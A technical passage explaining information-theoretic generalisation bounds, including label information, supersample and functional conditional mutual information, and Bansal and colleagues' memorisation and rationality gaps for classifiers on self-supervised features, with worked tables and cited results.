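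The terms in step 3 need not have the same distribution, so the argument also works if some inputs have noisier labels than others.

The coin-flip learners introduced at the start illustrate this bound because their three inputs are fixed. The table also includes the learner that packs all three labels into a single weight but has a training error rate of 37.5 percent.

| What the weights hold | Label information, in nats | Same-input loss minus training loss | Bound |
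|---|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 2.08 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| All three labels, in one weight | 2.08 | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| The majority label | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The first label, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Nothing about the labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that stores only the majority label holds at most 0.69 nats, however many coin flips there are. For 1,001 flips, the bound on the difference between training and test error is 0.019, and the actual difference is 0.013.

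The bound is loosest for the learner with one weight, whose predictions use little of what it stores. In this step the loss depends on the weights only through the predictions for the training inputs, so the same proof works if we replace the weights with those predictions. They hold 0.38 nats of information about the labels, which lowers the bound for this learner from 0.59 to 0.25.

With k classes, label information is at most log k nats per example, so the bound is at most √(log k/2) for any learner. This maximum is below 1 for up to seven classes and is 1.07 for ten.

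### Adding the step to new inputs

To bound the second step, define a new loss for each input, the classifier's expected loss on a fresh label for that input. This loss does not depend on the recorded labels. Applying the Xu–Raginsky argument to the inputs alone bounds the second step by √(I(w; x)/(2n)), and adding the two steps gives

|E[gap]| ≤ √(I(w; y | x)/(2n)) + √(I(w; x)/(2n))

This bound on the whole gap is never tighter than the original, because √a + √b is at least √(a + b), but it is at most √2 (about 1.41) times as large. Its advantage is the first term, which remains finite and valid even if the second is infinite.

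The next table shows the split for the three learners and for the learner that stores a midpoint. The interpolator in the last row predicts the true digit for almost every new image.

| Learner | Label information | Input information | Change from fresh labels | Change from new inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant classifier with a copied input | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
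| Midpoint | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) |
| Interpolator, 80% of labels wrong | 2.26 nats per image | over 3 nats per image | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

The interpolator's loss is lower on new images than on fresh labels for its training images. This is because the label it memorised for a training image agrees with a fresh label 1 time in 9, whereas the true digit, which it predicts on a new image, matches the recorded label 1 time in 5. Every interpolator of these labels has the same loss of 0.89 on fresh labels for the training images, since they all make the same predictions there. They can differ only in the second step, which label information does not limit.

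### Fixed inputs in statistics and transductive learning

Statisticians have long separated these two steps for regression. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) distinguish three settings. In the Fixed-X setting, the inputs are not random, and prediction uses the same inputs as training. In the Same-X setting, the training inputs are random, but prediction still uses them. In the Random-X setting, prediction uses newly drawn inputs. They note that the Fixed-X view is one of the most common in statistics, but consider the Random-X view more realistic for most prediction problems.

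Their counterpart of the first step is called optimism, and for squared error it has an exact formula:

same-input loss − training loss = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for the i-th training input, and the covariance is taken with the inputs fixed. (In the Same-X version, which averages over the inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani print 1/n, which should be 2/n.) For least-squares regression with p coefficients and noise variance s², the formula gives 2s²p/n.

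The formula also applies to binary classification, because squared error equals the 0-1 loss when labels and predictions are all 0 or 1. For the learner with one weight, each covariance is 1/16, which gives the exact difference of 0.125. Covariance measures only the label information that makes a prediction agree with its own label. The formula is exact for these two losses, while the information bound gives only an upper limit but applies to any loss between 0 and 1.

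Rosset and Tibshirani also show that the second step can raise or lower the loss. For least squares, they prove that the loss on new inputs is never lower, on average, than the same-input loss. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, a heavy penalty can make the predictions vary less on new inputs than on the training inputs, and the overall loss can then be lower too. *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (2025) extends the three settings and the definition of optimism to models that predict covariances instead of means.

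Transductive learning also treats the inputs as known. The learner receives all the inputs in advance, including those it will be tested on, but only some of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications* (Tang and Liu, 2023) bounds the gap in error between the labelled and unlabelled examples using the information that the trained model holds about which labels were selected for training. Label information instead concerns the values of the labels. A lookup table on noise-free data reveals exactly which examples had labels, so Tang and Liu's measure can detect the failure that label information misses. Their measure resembles supersample CMI, which measures information about which examples from a known pool were used for training.

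### The case for reducing label information first

Harutyunyan and colleagues advise reducing label information before input information. They correctly argue that when a network fits noisy labels, the label information in its weights grows in proportion to n, so the Xu–Raginsky bound stops improving with more data. For ten-class labels with 80 percent noise, the bound is vacuous from the start.

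However, the bound depends on the sum of label information and input information, so input information that grows in proportion to n stops it from shrinking as n grows, just as label information would. For the lookup table with 32-bit inputs, the label information is already zero and the bound is still 3.3.

The bound on the first step is a better argument for the advice. If label information is low, the training loss is a reliable estimate of the loss on fresh labels for the same inputs, however much information the weights hold about those inputs. This matters most for heavily corrupted data. LIMIT's gains on MNIST with 80 percent noise are consistent with this explanation, although nobody measured the label information of those networks.

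Memorising labels can add much less to the gap between training and test accuracy when most labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues' network, which fitted all the true CIFAR-10 labels, had a gap of about 14 percentage points. If 1 percent of the labels were random errors, fresh labels would disagree with the memorised ones about 2 percent of the time. The first step would then account for 2 of the 14 points, and new images for the other 12.

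It is also possible to limit both kinds of information at once. Xu and Raginsky show that minimising the training loss plus an upper bound on I(w; S) leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random with probability proportional to

Q(w) · exp(−γ · training loss)

Here Q is a distribution chosen before training, and γ controls how closely the weights fit the data. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between training and test loss is at most γ/(2n), even with continuous inputs. With 48,000 noisy MNIST images and γ = 4,800, this bound is 0.05. Since no classifier can have a test error below 80 percent on these labels, the average training error must be at least 75 percent. The Gibbs algorithm therefore cannot memorise many wrong labels at this setting, although it does not treat labels differently from inputs.

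Harutyunyan and colleagues go further and suggest that for "efficient" learning algorithms, limiting label information might be enough to get a meaningful bound. They do not define "efficient", and neither does Harutyunyan when repeating the hypothesis in 2023. The word cannot refer to running time, since filling a lookup table takes very little computation.

Perhaps an efficient algorithm is one that stores no more about the inputs than it needs for its predictions. Suppose its input information is at most c times its label information, for some constant c. The two-part bound then gives

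|E[gap]| ≤ (1 + √c) · √(I(w; y | x)/(2n))

and low label information is indeed enough. But this condition is too strict for noise-free labels. Label information is then zero, so input information would have to be zero as well, and the weights could not depend on the training set at all. Even the learner with the rounded midpoint fails the condition, although it generalises almost perfectly, because everything it learns from its labels counts as information about the inputs.

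A weaker condition is that input information grows more slowly than n. The rounded midpoint satisfies this condition, but the lookup table does not. The two-part bound proves the hypothesis under this condition, but the proof relies as much on the condition on input information as on the limit on label information.

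## A network trained on 75 digits: the other conditional mutual information

A convolutional network with about 3 million weights learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using only 75 MNIST images. It misclassified 9 percent of new images, and Harutyunyan reports an estimated upper bound of 22 percent on that error. I(w; y | x) could not have produced this bound, because most pictures of a 4 or a 9 leave almost no doubt about the label. I(w; y | x) is therefore close to zero for any network trained on them, however badly it does on new images.

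The bound comes from a different quantity, the one most generalisation researchers mean by "conditional mutual information" or "CMI". Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) introduced it in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* to measure how well someone with the trained weights can recognise the training examples. It is also called supersample CMI, after the pool of examples, or "supersample", in its definition.

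### A pool of pairs and a coin flip for each

The construction has three steps:

1. Draw 2n labelled examples independently from the data distribution and arrange them in n pairs. These examples form the pool.
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to choose one of its two examples. The n results together are U.
3. Train on the n chosen examples and leave the others unused.

Supersample CMI is then

I(w; U | pool)

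An observer knows the whole pool, labels included, and tries to work out from the weights which example of each pair the learner trained on. The unused examples exist only in the analysis, so the learner still receives n independent examples.

For a loss between 0 and 1, with the information in nats, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2 · I(w; U | pool)/n)

The proof follows that of the Xu–Raginsky bound, but the pool is fixed and the flips replace the training set. It uses the average difference in loss between the unused and the chosen example of each pair. The unused examples act as test data, so the expected value of this average is the generalisation gap. If the weights were independent of the flips, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The differences lie between −1 and 1, so σ is 1 instead of 1/2.

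The n fair coin flips have an entropy of n bits, so the weights cannot hold more than n bits of information about them. Copying one real-valued input into the weights can make I(w; S) infinite, but it adds at most 1 bit to the supersample CMI, because the observer only has to decide which of two known examples was used for training. A learner that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the rest has a supersample CMI of k bits.

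At the maximum of n bits, the bound is √(2 log 2), or 1.18, which guarantees nothing. The bound drops below 1 when the weights hold less than 0.72 bits of information per flip. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that the expected test loss is at most twice the expected training loss plus 3 · I(w; U | pool)/n. This second bound is better if the training loss is zero and the weights hold little information about the flips.

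The weights depend on the pool and the flips only through the training set, so the chain rule gives

I(w; S) = I(w; pool) + I(w; U | pool)

Supersample CMI therefore never exceeds the full information, I(w; S). Its bound can still be looser than the Xu–Raginsky bound, because it has a factor of 2 under the square root where the Xu–Raginsky bound has 1/2. The supersample bound is tighter only if supersample CMI is less than a quarter of I(w; S).

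### What the observer knows

For label information, the observer knows the training inputs and wants to learn their labels, whereas for supersample CMI, the observer knows 2n complete examples and wants to learn which half the learner used.

Suppose a learner stores the list of its training labels in order and ignores the images. If the labels are random and come from ten equally likely classes, its weights hold 3.32 bits of label information per example. Its supersample CMI is 0.9 bits per example, because a stored label reveals which example in a pair was used for training only if the two labels differ, which happens nine times in ten. If the images instead determine the labels, label information falls to zero, but supersample CMI is still 0.9 bits per example.

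Supersample CMI is zero only if the learner's weights do not depend on its training set. This is because the chosen and unused halves of a pool are two independent training sets, and if the weights carry no information about the flips, both halves must produce the same distribution of weights. Zero supersample CMI therefore implies zero label information, but not the reverse.

The table compares the two quantities for several simple learners with 1,000 training examples each. The first three appeared earlier, with noise-free labels.

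| Learner | Label information, in bits | Supersample CMI, in bits | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| Constant classifier with a copied input | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0 | about 4 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| Constant classifier with a list of random ten-class labels | 3,322 | 900 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Random weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full information is infinite for the first three learners, but supersample CMI separates the lookup table from the other two. The midpoint reveals the closest training input on each side of the cut-off. Below the cut-off, that training input is the closest in the pool with probability 1/2, the second closest with probability 1/4, and so on, so identifying it takes 2 bits. The same holds above the cut-off, and the total of 4 bits hardly changes with n. With 4 bits and no training errors, the second bound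 limits this learner's test error to 0.8 percent.

### Predictions instead of weights

Supersample CMI computed from weights is of little use for a deterministically trained network. Different selections from the pool usually produce at least slightly different weights, so someone who can repeat the training can identify the selection from the weights. The weights then reveal all n bits of the selection, and the bound is 1.18 whether or not the network generalises.

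In *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) replace the weights with the network's predictions for the pool and call the result functional CMI, or f-CMI. The network computes its predictions from its weights, so the predictions cannot contain more information about the flips than the weights do. Information in unused weights no longer counts, and the bound for both constant classifiers in the table falls to zero.

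The observer has to see predictions for both examples of each pair. A lookup table has a large generalisation gap, but it gives the same answer for every unused example, so its predictions for those examples alone would reveal nothing about the flips. Predictions for the chosen examples alone would reveal too much, because the observer could compare them with the labels in the pool.

The tightest of these bounds treats each pair separately:

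|E[gap]| ≤ average over pairs of √(2 · I(predictions for the pair; its flip))

The information is computed for a fixed pool, and the square roots are then averaged over pools as well. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) had already tightened the weight-based bound by considering subsets of the flips. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that larger subsets never improve the bound, so the version with single pairs is the tightest and the easiest to compute. For the lookup table, the predictions reveal the flip unless both labels in the pair are 0, which gives a bound of 0.88, compared with an actual gap of 0.5.

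### Estimating the bound for 75 digits

In their main MNIST experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network with about 200,000 weights for 200 epochs. They fixed the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the images, which made training deterministic. Making every layer four times as wide raised the number of weights to about 3 million but left the results largely unchanged.

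To estimate the bound, they drew a pool of images, trained the network on many random selections from it, and recorded the predictions for each pair. With two classes, a pair's predictions have four possible combinations and its flip has two results, so eight frequencies are enough to calculate the mutual information. They repeated this for several pools and averaged the results.

If the network fits all 75 training labels, and the predictions for each pair carry the same amount of information about its flip, then a bound of 22 percent on the test error corresponds to about 0.035 bits per pair.

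The same method does not work for I(w; y | x), for two reasons. First, it would require many sets of labels for the same images, drawn from the true label distribution. Coin flips can be repeated as often as needed, but a real dataset usually has only one recorded label per image. Second, even when researchers add the label noise themselves and can redraw it, they cannot tabulate the joint distribution of millions of weights and thousands of labels. They could, however, estimate the information between each prediction and its own label, which would be enough to bound the step from training labels to fresh labels for the same inputs.

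The 22 percent figure is an estimate from a limited number of training runs, not a guarantee. Computing it also requires twice as many labelled images as the network trains on, and anyone with the 75 unused images can measure the test error directly. The bound is more useful for explaining why the gap is small. The network behaves much the same on the images it trained on as on the ones it did not.

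The bound was also non-trivial on a harder task, in which Harutyunyan and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The gap was 5 percentage points and the bound was 16. The bound was also about three times the gap for other training set sizes. In some runs, the bound was large early in training even though the gap was tiny. They compare this to attacks that can detect training examples even in models that generalise well.

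Like the Xu–Raginsky bound, these bounds limit only the average gap. Harutyunyan shows that, without further assumptions, the information weights hold about single examples cannot also bound the gap of an individual training run, but information about pairs of examples can.

### Convex problems where accurate weights reveal the training set

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner uses random examples to choose weights with a low expected loss, and the loss on each example is convex in the weights. For many of these problems, theorists know how many examples the learner needs, so they can check whether a bound gives the right number.

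*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves that several information-theoretic frameworks, including supersample CMI and its variants, cannot establish the best possible worst-case rates for gradient descent. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that a bound based on the information about single examples can also fail in this setting.

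*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to every accurate learner. Let ε be the learner's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. In some problems with bounded weights, any learner that achieves a small ε has a supersample CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some data distribution. These problems can be learned from order 1/ε² examples, and the weights of a learner trained on that many reveal a fixed share of the flips. The generalisation bound then stays constant as n grows, even though the learner keeps improving. For strongly convex losses, whose upward curvature is always above some fixed minimum, the CMI is at least of order 1/ε.

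In one of these problems, each example z is a list of D numbers, each either 1/√D or −1/√D. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, and the weights w have length at most 1. Suppose the signs are random, D is 100 million, and a learner points w along the average of 100 examples. The inner product of w with each training example is then about 0.1, because that example contributed to the average. The inner product with an unused example is typically about 0.0001 in size, so an observer can recover every flip. For this loss, the bound is √(8 · I(w; U | pool)/n), which equals 2.35 for any n, but the actual gap is about 1/√n, or 0.1.

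Attias and colleagues make some signs slightly more common than others, so a learner must learn this bias to be accurate. They prove that an adversary can identify a large share of the training examples while almost never flagging an unused one. Their result requires the dimension to grow much faster than n, and a distribution chosen to be difficult for the learner. Supersample CMI therefore cannot give a general account of convex learning, but its bound can still be useful for ordinary data, as it is for the 75 digits.

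*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) finds a similar need to memorise in classification. It measures I(w; S | θ), the information the weights hold about the training set S minus the information they hold about the data distribution θ. To distinguish a Gaussian cluster in d dimensions from background noise, a learner with n examples must hold at least order d/n bits of this information, so more data reduces the need to memorise.

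### Compressing the weights before measuring

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) avoid the failure in these convex problems by measuring a compressed version of the weights. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers, then round those numbers or add noise to them. One part of their bound depends on the supersample CMI of the compressed weights, and the other on how much the compression changes the generalisation gap.

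For the problem with loss −⟨w, z⟩, keeping a single number is enough. The bound is then 8/√n for any learner, distribution and number of dimensions. With 100 examples the bound is 0.8, which is eight times the actual gap in the example above, but it shrinks at the same rate as the gap. In the strongly convex version, where order 1/ε examples are enough, the bound is of order √ε, which is still larger than ε.

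Sefidgaran and colleagues note that Attias and colleagues did not test prediction-based versions of supersample CMI on their examples. They also question whether memorisation is necessary. For every learner in this problem, they construct a compressed learner that has almost the same average gap and whose training examples no adversary can reliably identify. This does not contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, which requires weights of bounded length, because the compressed weights can be much longer than the original ones, though they equal them on average.

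Liu and colleagues strengthened the part of this argument about adversaries. Suppose supersample CMI grows more slowly than n, and an adversary flags at least 60 percent of the training examples with probability q. For large n, the adversary must then also flag more than 59 percent of the unused examples, with probability close to q or higher. The 59 percent can be replaced by any other share below 60 percent.

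### Bounds with larger and smaller pools

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) connects many of these bounds by varying the size of the pool. The pool has n + m examples, of which m stay unused. Setting m = 1 gives a known leave-one-out bound. If the set of possible weights is finite, the information about the selection approaches I(w; S) as m grows without limit, and the bound becomes the Xu–Raginsky bound.

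A small pool is easier to analyse but can give a much worse bound. Suppose the data are zeros and ones, 40 percent of them ones, and the learner outputs their average. With squared error as the loss, the gap is 0.48/n. As n grows, the leave-one-out bound approaches 0.58 instead of zero, because anyone who knows all n + 1 values and the average of n of them can calculate the omitted value. Increasing m lowers the bound in this example.

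Lu and colleagues also compare f-CMI with later bounds. These replace the predictions for a pair with its two losses, then with the difference between those losses, and finally with losses reduced to two values. Each step discards information about the flip that does not affect the gap, and the last version characterises the gap exactly. Unlike weight-based bounds, each of these bounds applies only to the loss function used to compute it.

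## A simple classifier on self-supervised features: a case where label information gives a useful bound

An image classifier can learn in two stages. First, a large network called the encoder learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. The encoder is then kept fixed while a small classifier learns to predict labels from these features. Only the small classifier is trained on labels, so only its weights can hold label information, however large the encoder is.

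Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, used label information to bound the generalisation gap of simple classifiers trained on self-supervised features, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their bound also needs two assumptions about how training responds to wrong labels, because label information alone does not limit how a classifier behaves on new inputs.

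### Where the label information sits

Self-supervised learning means learning features without labels. In SimCLR and MoCo, two of the methods that Bansal and colleagues tested, the encoder processes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image. Training makes the features of the two versions more similar and those of different images less similar. The second stage usually fits a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class.

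A ResNet-18 encoder has about 11 million weights and produces 512 features per image, so a linear classifier for ten classes needs only 5,130 weights. If r stands for the encoder's weights and g for the classifier's, then w = (r, g) and the chain rule gives

I(w; y | x) = I(r; y | x) + I(g; y | x, r) = I(g; y | x, r)

The term I(r; y | x) is zero because the encoder depends only on the images and on chance. The encoder may still hold any amount of information about the images. In these experiments, it was trained on the same images that were later used to fit the classifier.

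### Corrupting some labels on purpose

CIFAR-10 images mostly determine their labels, which leaves little label information to measure, so Bansal and colleagues add label noise. They train once on the original labels and once on noisy labels, where each label has a small probability η, such as 5 percent, of being replaced with a random one. Some random labels are correct by chance, so with k classes the share of wrong labels is q = η(1 − 1/k), which is 4.5 percent when η is 5 percent and k is 10.

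They then compare four accuracies, always counting a prediction as correct if it matches the original label.

| Accuracy | Labels used in training | Images used to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Original | All training images |
| Train(η) | Partly corrupted | All training images |
| NTrain(η) | Partly corrupted | Training images with a wrong label |
| Test | Original | New images |

The differences between these accuracies define three gaps:

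robustness gap = max(0, Train − Train(η))

memorisation gap = max(0, Train(η) − NTrain(η))

rationality gap = max(0, NTrain(η) − Test)

The robustness gap is the accuracy lost on the training images when some labels are corrupted. The memorisation gap is large if the classifier reproduces the wrong labels it was given, since it then misclassifies the images with those labels.

The rationality gap compares a wrong label with no label. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (2020), a blog post about the work, Bansal and colleagues say that a classifier should be no more likely to recognise a dog if the training set contains its picture labelled "cat" than if the picture is absent. They call a training method irrational if the wrong label leads to clearly better predictions than no label.

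Without the zeros, the three differences add up to exactly Train − Test, because the terms in the middle cancel. Replacing negative differences by zero can only increase the sum, so

Train − Test ≤ robustness gap + memorisation gap + rationality gap

The next table applies this to two classifiers with 4.5 percent of their training labels wrong. The interpolating network's test accuracy is rounded from that of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The linear classifier's figures are invented for illustration.

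| | Interpolating network | Linear classifier on fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 100% | 91% |
| Train(η) | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| NTrain(η) | 0% | 89% |
| Test | 86% | 90% |
| Robustness gap | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Memorisation gap | 95.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rationality gap | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the three gaps | 100 points | 2 points |
| Actual generalisation gap | 14 points | 1 point |

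Corrupting the labels also shows that the lookup table memorises labels, even though its label information was zero on noise-free data. It returns every wrong label it was given, so its memorisation gap is nearly 100 points.

### The theorem and its proof

Bansal and colleagues bound the memorisation gap by the information that the classifier's predictions carry about the corruption. Let y be the original labels and ỹ the partly corrupted ones. Number the classes from 0 to k − 1, and pick a training image i at random. Its deviation is the predicted label minus the original label, and its noise is the recorded label minus the original label, both modulo k. They define the complexity C of the second stage as

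C = n · I(deviation; noise)

and prove that

memorisation gap ≤ (1/η) · √(C/(2n))

The proof uses only two events about the random image. Let A be the event that the classifier predicts the image's original label, and B the event that the image's recorded label is wrong.

1. By definition, Train(η) is P(A) and NTrain(η) is P(A and B)/P(B). The difference between them is therefore [P(A)P(B) − P(A and B)]/P(B).
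2. The bracket compares the probability of "A and B" if the two events were independent with its real probability. Pinsker's inequality says that if two distributions have a KL divergence of D nats, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(D/2). Here D is I(A; B), so the memorisation gap is at most √(I(A; B)/2)/P(B).
3. The deviation determines whether A happened, and the noise determines whether B happened. Hence I(A; B) cannot exceed I(deviation; noise), which is C/n.

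The proof uses η for P(B), but P(B) is q under random replacement. The correct bound is one-ninth larger than the published one for ten classes, though the difference is negligible for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

C is also at most the entropy of the fitted classifier, and therefore at most the average length of any code that describes it. This gives the informal version of the theorem, that a classifier has a small memorisation gap if its complexity is much smaller than the size of its training set.

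### How C relates to label information

The corruptions of different images are independent, so the information that each prediction carries about its own label's corruption adds up to no more than the weights hold about the whole list. With all the information averaged over training sets, this gives

C ≤ I(w; ỹ | x, y)

The right side is the information that the weights hold about the corrupted labels beyond what the images and the original labels provide. It is one part of the label information in the run with corrupted labels:

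I(w; ỹ | x) = I(w; y | x) + I(w; ỹ | x, y)

All three terms refer to the weights from that run. The equation follows from the chain rule, because the weights depend on the original labels only through the images and the corrupted labels. If the images determine the original labels, I(w; y | x) is zero, and I(w; ỹ | x, y) equals the label information of the corrupted run. So the theorem uses label information from one training run to help bound the generalisation gap of another, whose own label information may be zero.

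C can be far smaller than the label information because it measures only the information each prediction gives about its own label. With η at 5 percent, the noise in 50,000 ten-class labels has an entropy of about 20,400 bits. The linear classifier's 5,130 weights can store about 164,000 bits at 32 bits each, so they may encode all of this noise if the fitting is deterministic.

Substituting the full 20,400 bits for C gives a bound of more than 800 percentage points on the memorisation gap. The bound is below 100 points only if C is less than about 290 bits, which is under a tenth of a bit per weight. Having few weights is therefore not enough to make the theorem useful, and someone has to measure the information in the predictions.

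A larger η relaxes this requirement, because the permitted information per label grows with η². But more wrong labels also harm training more, so the robustness gap rises.

### The measured bounds

C is practical to estimate because it pools all the images. From a run with known corruptions, one can count how often each deviation occurs with each kind of noise.

| Encoder and dataset | Bound on the gap, in points | Actual gap, in points |
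|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101, ImageNet | 47.90 | 0.63 |
| MoCo V2, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 14.14 | 1.43 |
| MoCo V2, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 3.47 | −7.35 |

The ImageNet bound is 76 times the actual gap, but it rules out most of the gap's possible range. Bansal and colleagues computed the bound for only two models on ImageNet because of limited computing resources.

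The lowest bound, 3.47 points, comes from the run with augmentation, where the classifier is fitted on randomly altered copies of the images. This run is a weak test of the bound because its gap is negative, and any bound above zero holds for a negative gap. The gap is probably negative because the altered training images are harder to classify than the unaltered test images. The run without augmentation is a fairer test, and its bound is ten times the gap.

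Pinsker's inequality causes much of this looseness. When a classifier is right on 90 percent of its training images and 4.5 percent of the labels are wrong, a small memorisation gap of m points gives a bound of about 8m, even if C contains only the information in A and B. Adding the three measured gaps gives a much tighter result, which Bansal and colleagues describe as typically close to the actual gap.

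At η = 5 percent, a bound of 14.14 points implies that C is at most 5 nats over all 50,000 images. This linear classifier's predictions therefore revealed almost nothing about which labels were wrong.

### Ordinary supervised training

If one network learns both the features and the labels, nothing prevents its millions of weights from storing label information. Bansal and colleagues compared such networks with two-stage classifiers on CIFAR-10. As they increased the label noise, test accuracy fell for both, but the ordinary networks could still fit all their training labels, while the two-stage classifiers' training accuracy fell along with their test accuracy.

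Once a network interpolates, the three gaps always sum to 100 points, because the network scores 100 percent on the original labels in one run and zero on the wrongly labelled images in the other. The sum therefore does not depend on how well the network predicts new images. Bansal and colleagues found small robustness and rationality gaps for ordinary networks too, so nearly all of the sum comes from the memorisation gap.

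Li and colleagues, who developed the method for finding memorised wrong labels from gradients, found that fitting a wrong label moved an image's features away from its true class. For each wrongly labelled image, they looked for the class, other than the recorded one, whose images had the most similar features. It was the true class for at most 8 percent of these images, and less often than chance in every CIFAR-10 setting. A fixed encoder prevents this shift because training can move only the boundaries between classes.

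A linear classifier can nevertheless memorise a lot if it has many features and few examples. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted linear classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used encoders trained on labelled ImageNet images but not on CIFAR-10 labels. With an EfficientNet-B0 encoder, which has 1,280 features, the classifier had more than twice as many weights as training images. Its test accuracy fell from 88.8 percent with correct training labels to 49.0 percent when 40 percent of them were wrong.

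Keeping only the 60 or so directions in which the features vary most raised accuracy to 85.0 percent. Keeping the same number of random directions helped less. The first 40 directions contained almost 99 percent of the measured differences between class averages, so the remaining ones mainly gave the classifier more ways to fit wrong labels. Using 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose a stronger penalty on the weights raised accuracy slightly more, to 85.9 percent, even though the classifier kept all its features and trained on only 4,000 images.

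### An encoder that works only on its training images

Bansal and colleagues point out that a method can have a small memorisation gap but a large generalisation gap. Suppose an encoder produces excellent features for its training images and useless ones for all others. A linear classifier trained on these features can learn the training labels well without fitting a few wrong ones, so its robustness and memorisation gaps are small. Its generalisation gap is large because it can only guess the labels of new images.

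In the earlier example of a linear classifier, this would lower Test from 90 to 10 percent and leave the other three accuracies unchanged. The generalisation gap would be 81 points, 79 of them from the rationality gap. The assumption that the rationality gap is small therefore excludes this method. The encoder fails by treating its training images differently from new ones, so without this assumption, excluding the method would require a limit on input information.

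Measuring the rationality gap to add it to the bound requires test data, because its formula contains the test accuracy. Anyone who has the test accuracy can already calculate the generalisation gap without the bound.

Bansal and colleagues give a reason to expect small rationality gaps when training and test images come from the same source. If NTrain(η) were much higher than Test, one could classify each new image by giving it a random label, adding it to the training set and training again. The new image would then be like a training image with a corrupted label, so accuracy would rise to about NTrain(η). An irrational method could therefore be made more accurate, but this would take a complete training run for every new image.

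### Later evidence on rationality

The blog post lists rigorous bounds on robustness and rationality as an open problem. In *RATT*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) proved, for some methods, a statement closely related to the rationality assumption. They add randomly labelled images to a correctly labelled training set and compare the network's errors on wrongly labelled training images with its errors on new, wrongly labelled images. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means predicting the correct one, so the error on wrongly labelled training images is NTrain and the error on new ones is the test accuracy of the same run.

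For a method that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, they prove that NTrain exceeds this test accuracy by no more than sampling error. The proof compares the chosen classifier with the one that would be best if the wrongly labelled training images were replaced by their whole distribution. This alternative does not depend on which wrongly labelled images were drawn, so it does about equally well on them and on new ones. If the chosen classifier matched the wrong labels less often in training than on new images, the alternative would have made fewer training errors, so the method would have chosen it instead.

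Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained with squared error, provided that removing one training example changes the predictions little on average. In this case, if the classifier already predicts an example's label, adding that example to the training set never makes it predict a different one.

For deep networks they had to assume the property. It implies a lower limit on test accuracy, and the actual accuracy never fell below this limit for the networks they tested on image and text data. For BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the limit was 79.8 percent and the actual accuracy was 88.04 percent. With two classes, an accuracy clearly below the limit would have revealed irrational behaviour, but a small rationality gap could go undetected because the limit allows for sampling error.

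These theorems do not rule out the encoder that works only on its training images. They assume that training images and new images have the same distribution, but an encoder that has already learned from the training images may represent them differently from new ones. The linear classifier can then be rational for any fixed set of features even though the whole method is not.

Real encoders treat their training images differently from other images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the object in an ImageNet picture from the features of a piece of its background. They compared an encoder trained on that picture with one trained on other pictures, to discount what could be guessed from the background without having trained on the picture. They concluded that an encoder trained with VICReg, a self-supervised method, had memorised at least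 10 percent of its training images in this sense.

As the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, the generalisation gap of a linear classifier on VICReg's features fell by more than half, while the measure of this memorisation hardly changed. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, even found that encoders that memorised more of their training images did better on later tasks. An encoder can therefore hold information about its training images without its features being worse on new ones.

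In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) estimated how much accuracy is lost because the encoder works less well on new images, which is the effect that matters for the counterexample. They fitted linear classifiers on most of the ImageNet training images and tested them on the rest, which had been used to train the encoder but not the classifier. Their estimate is the difference between this accuracy and the accuracy on ordinary test images, which had been used to train neither.

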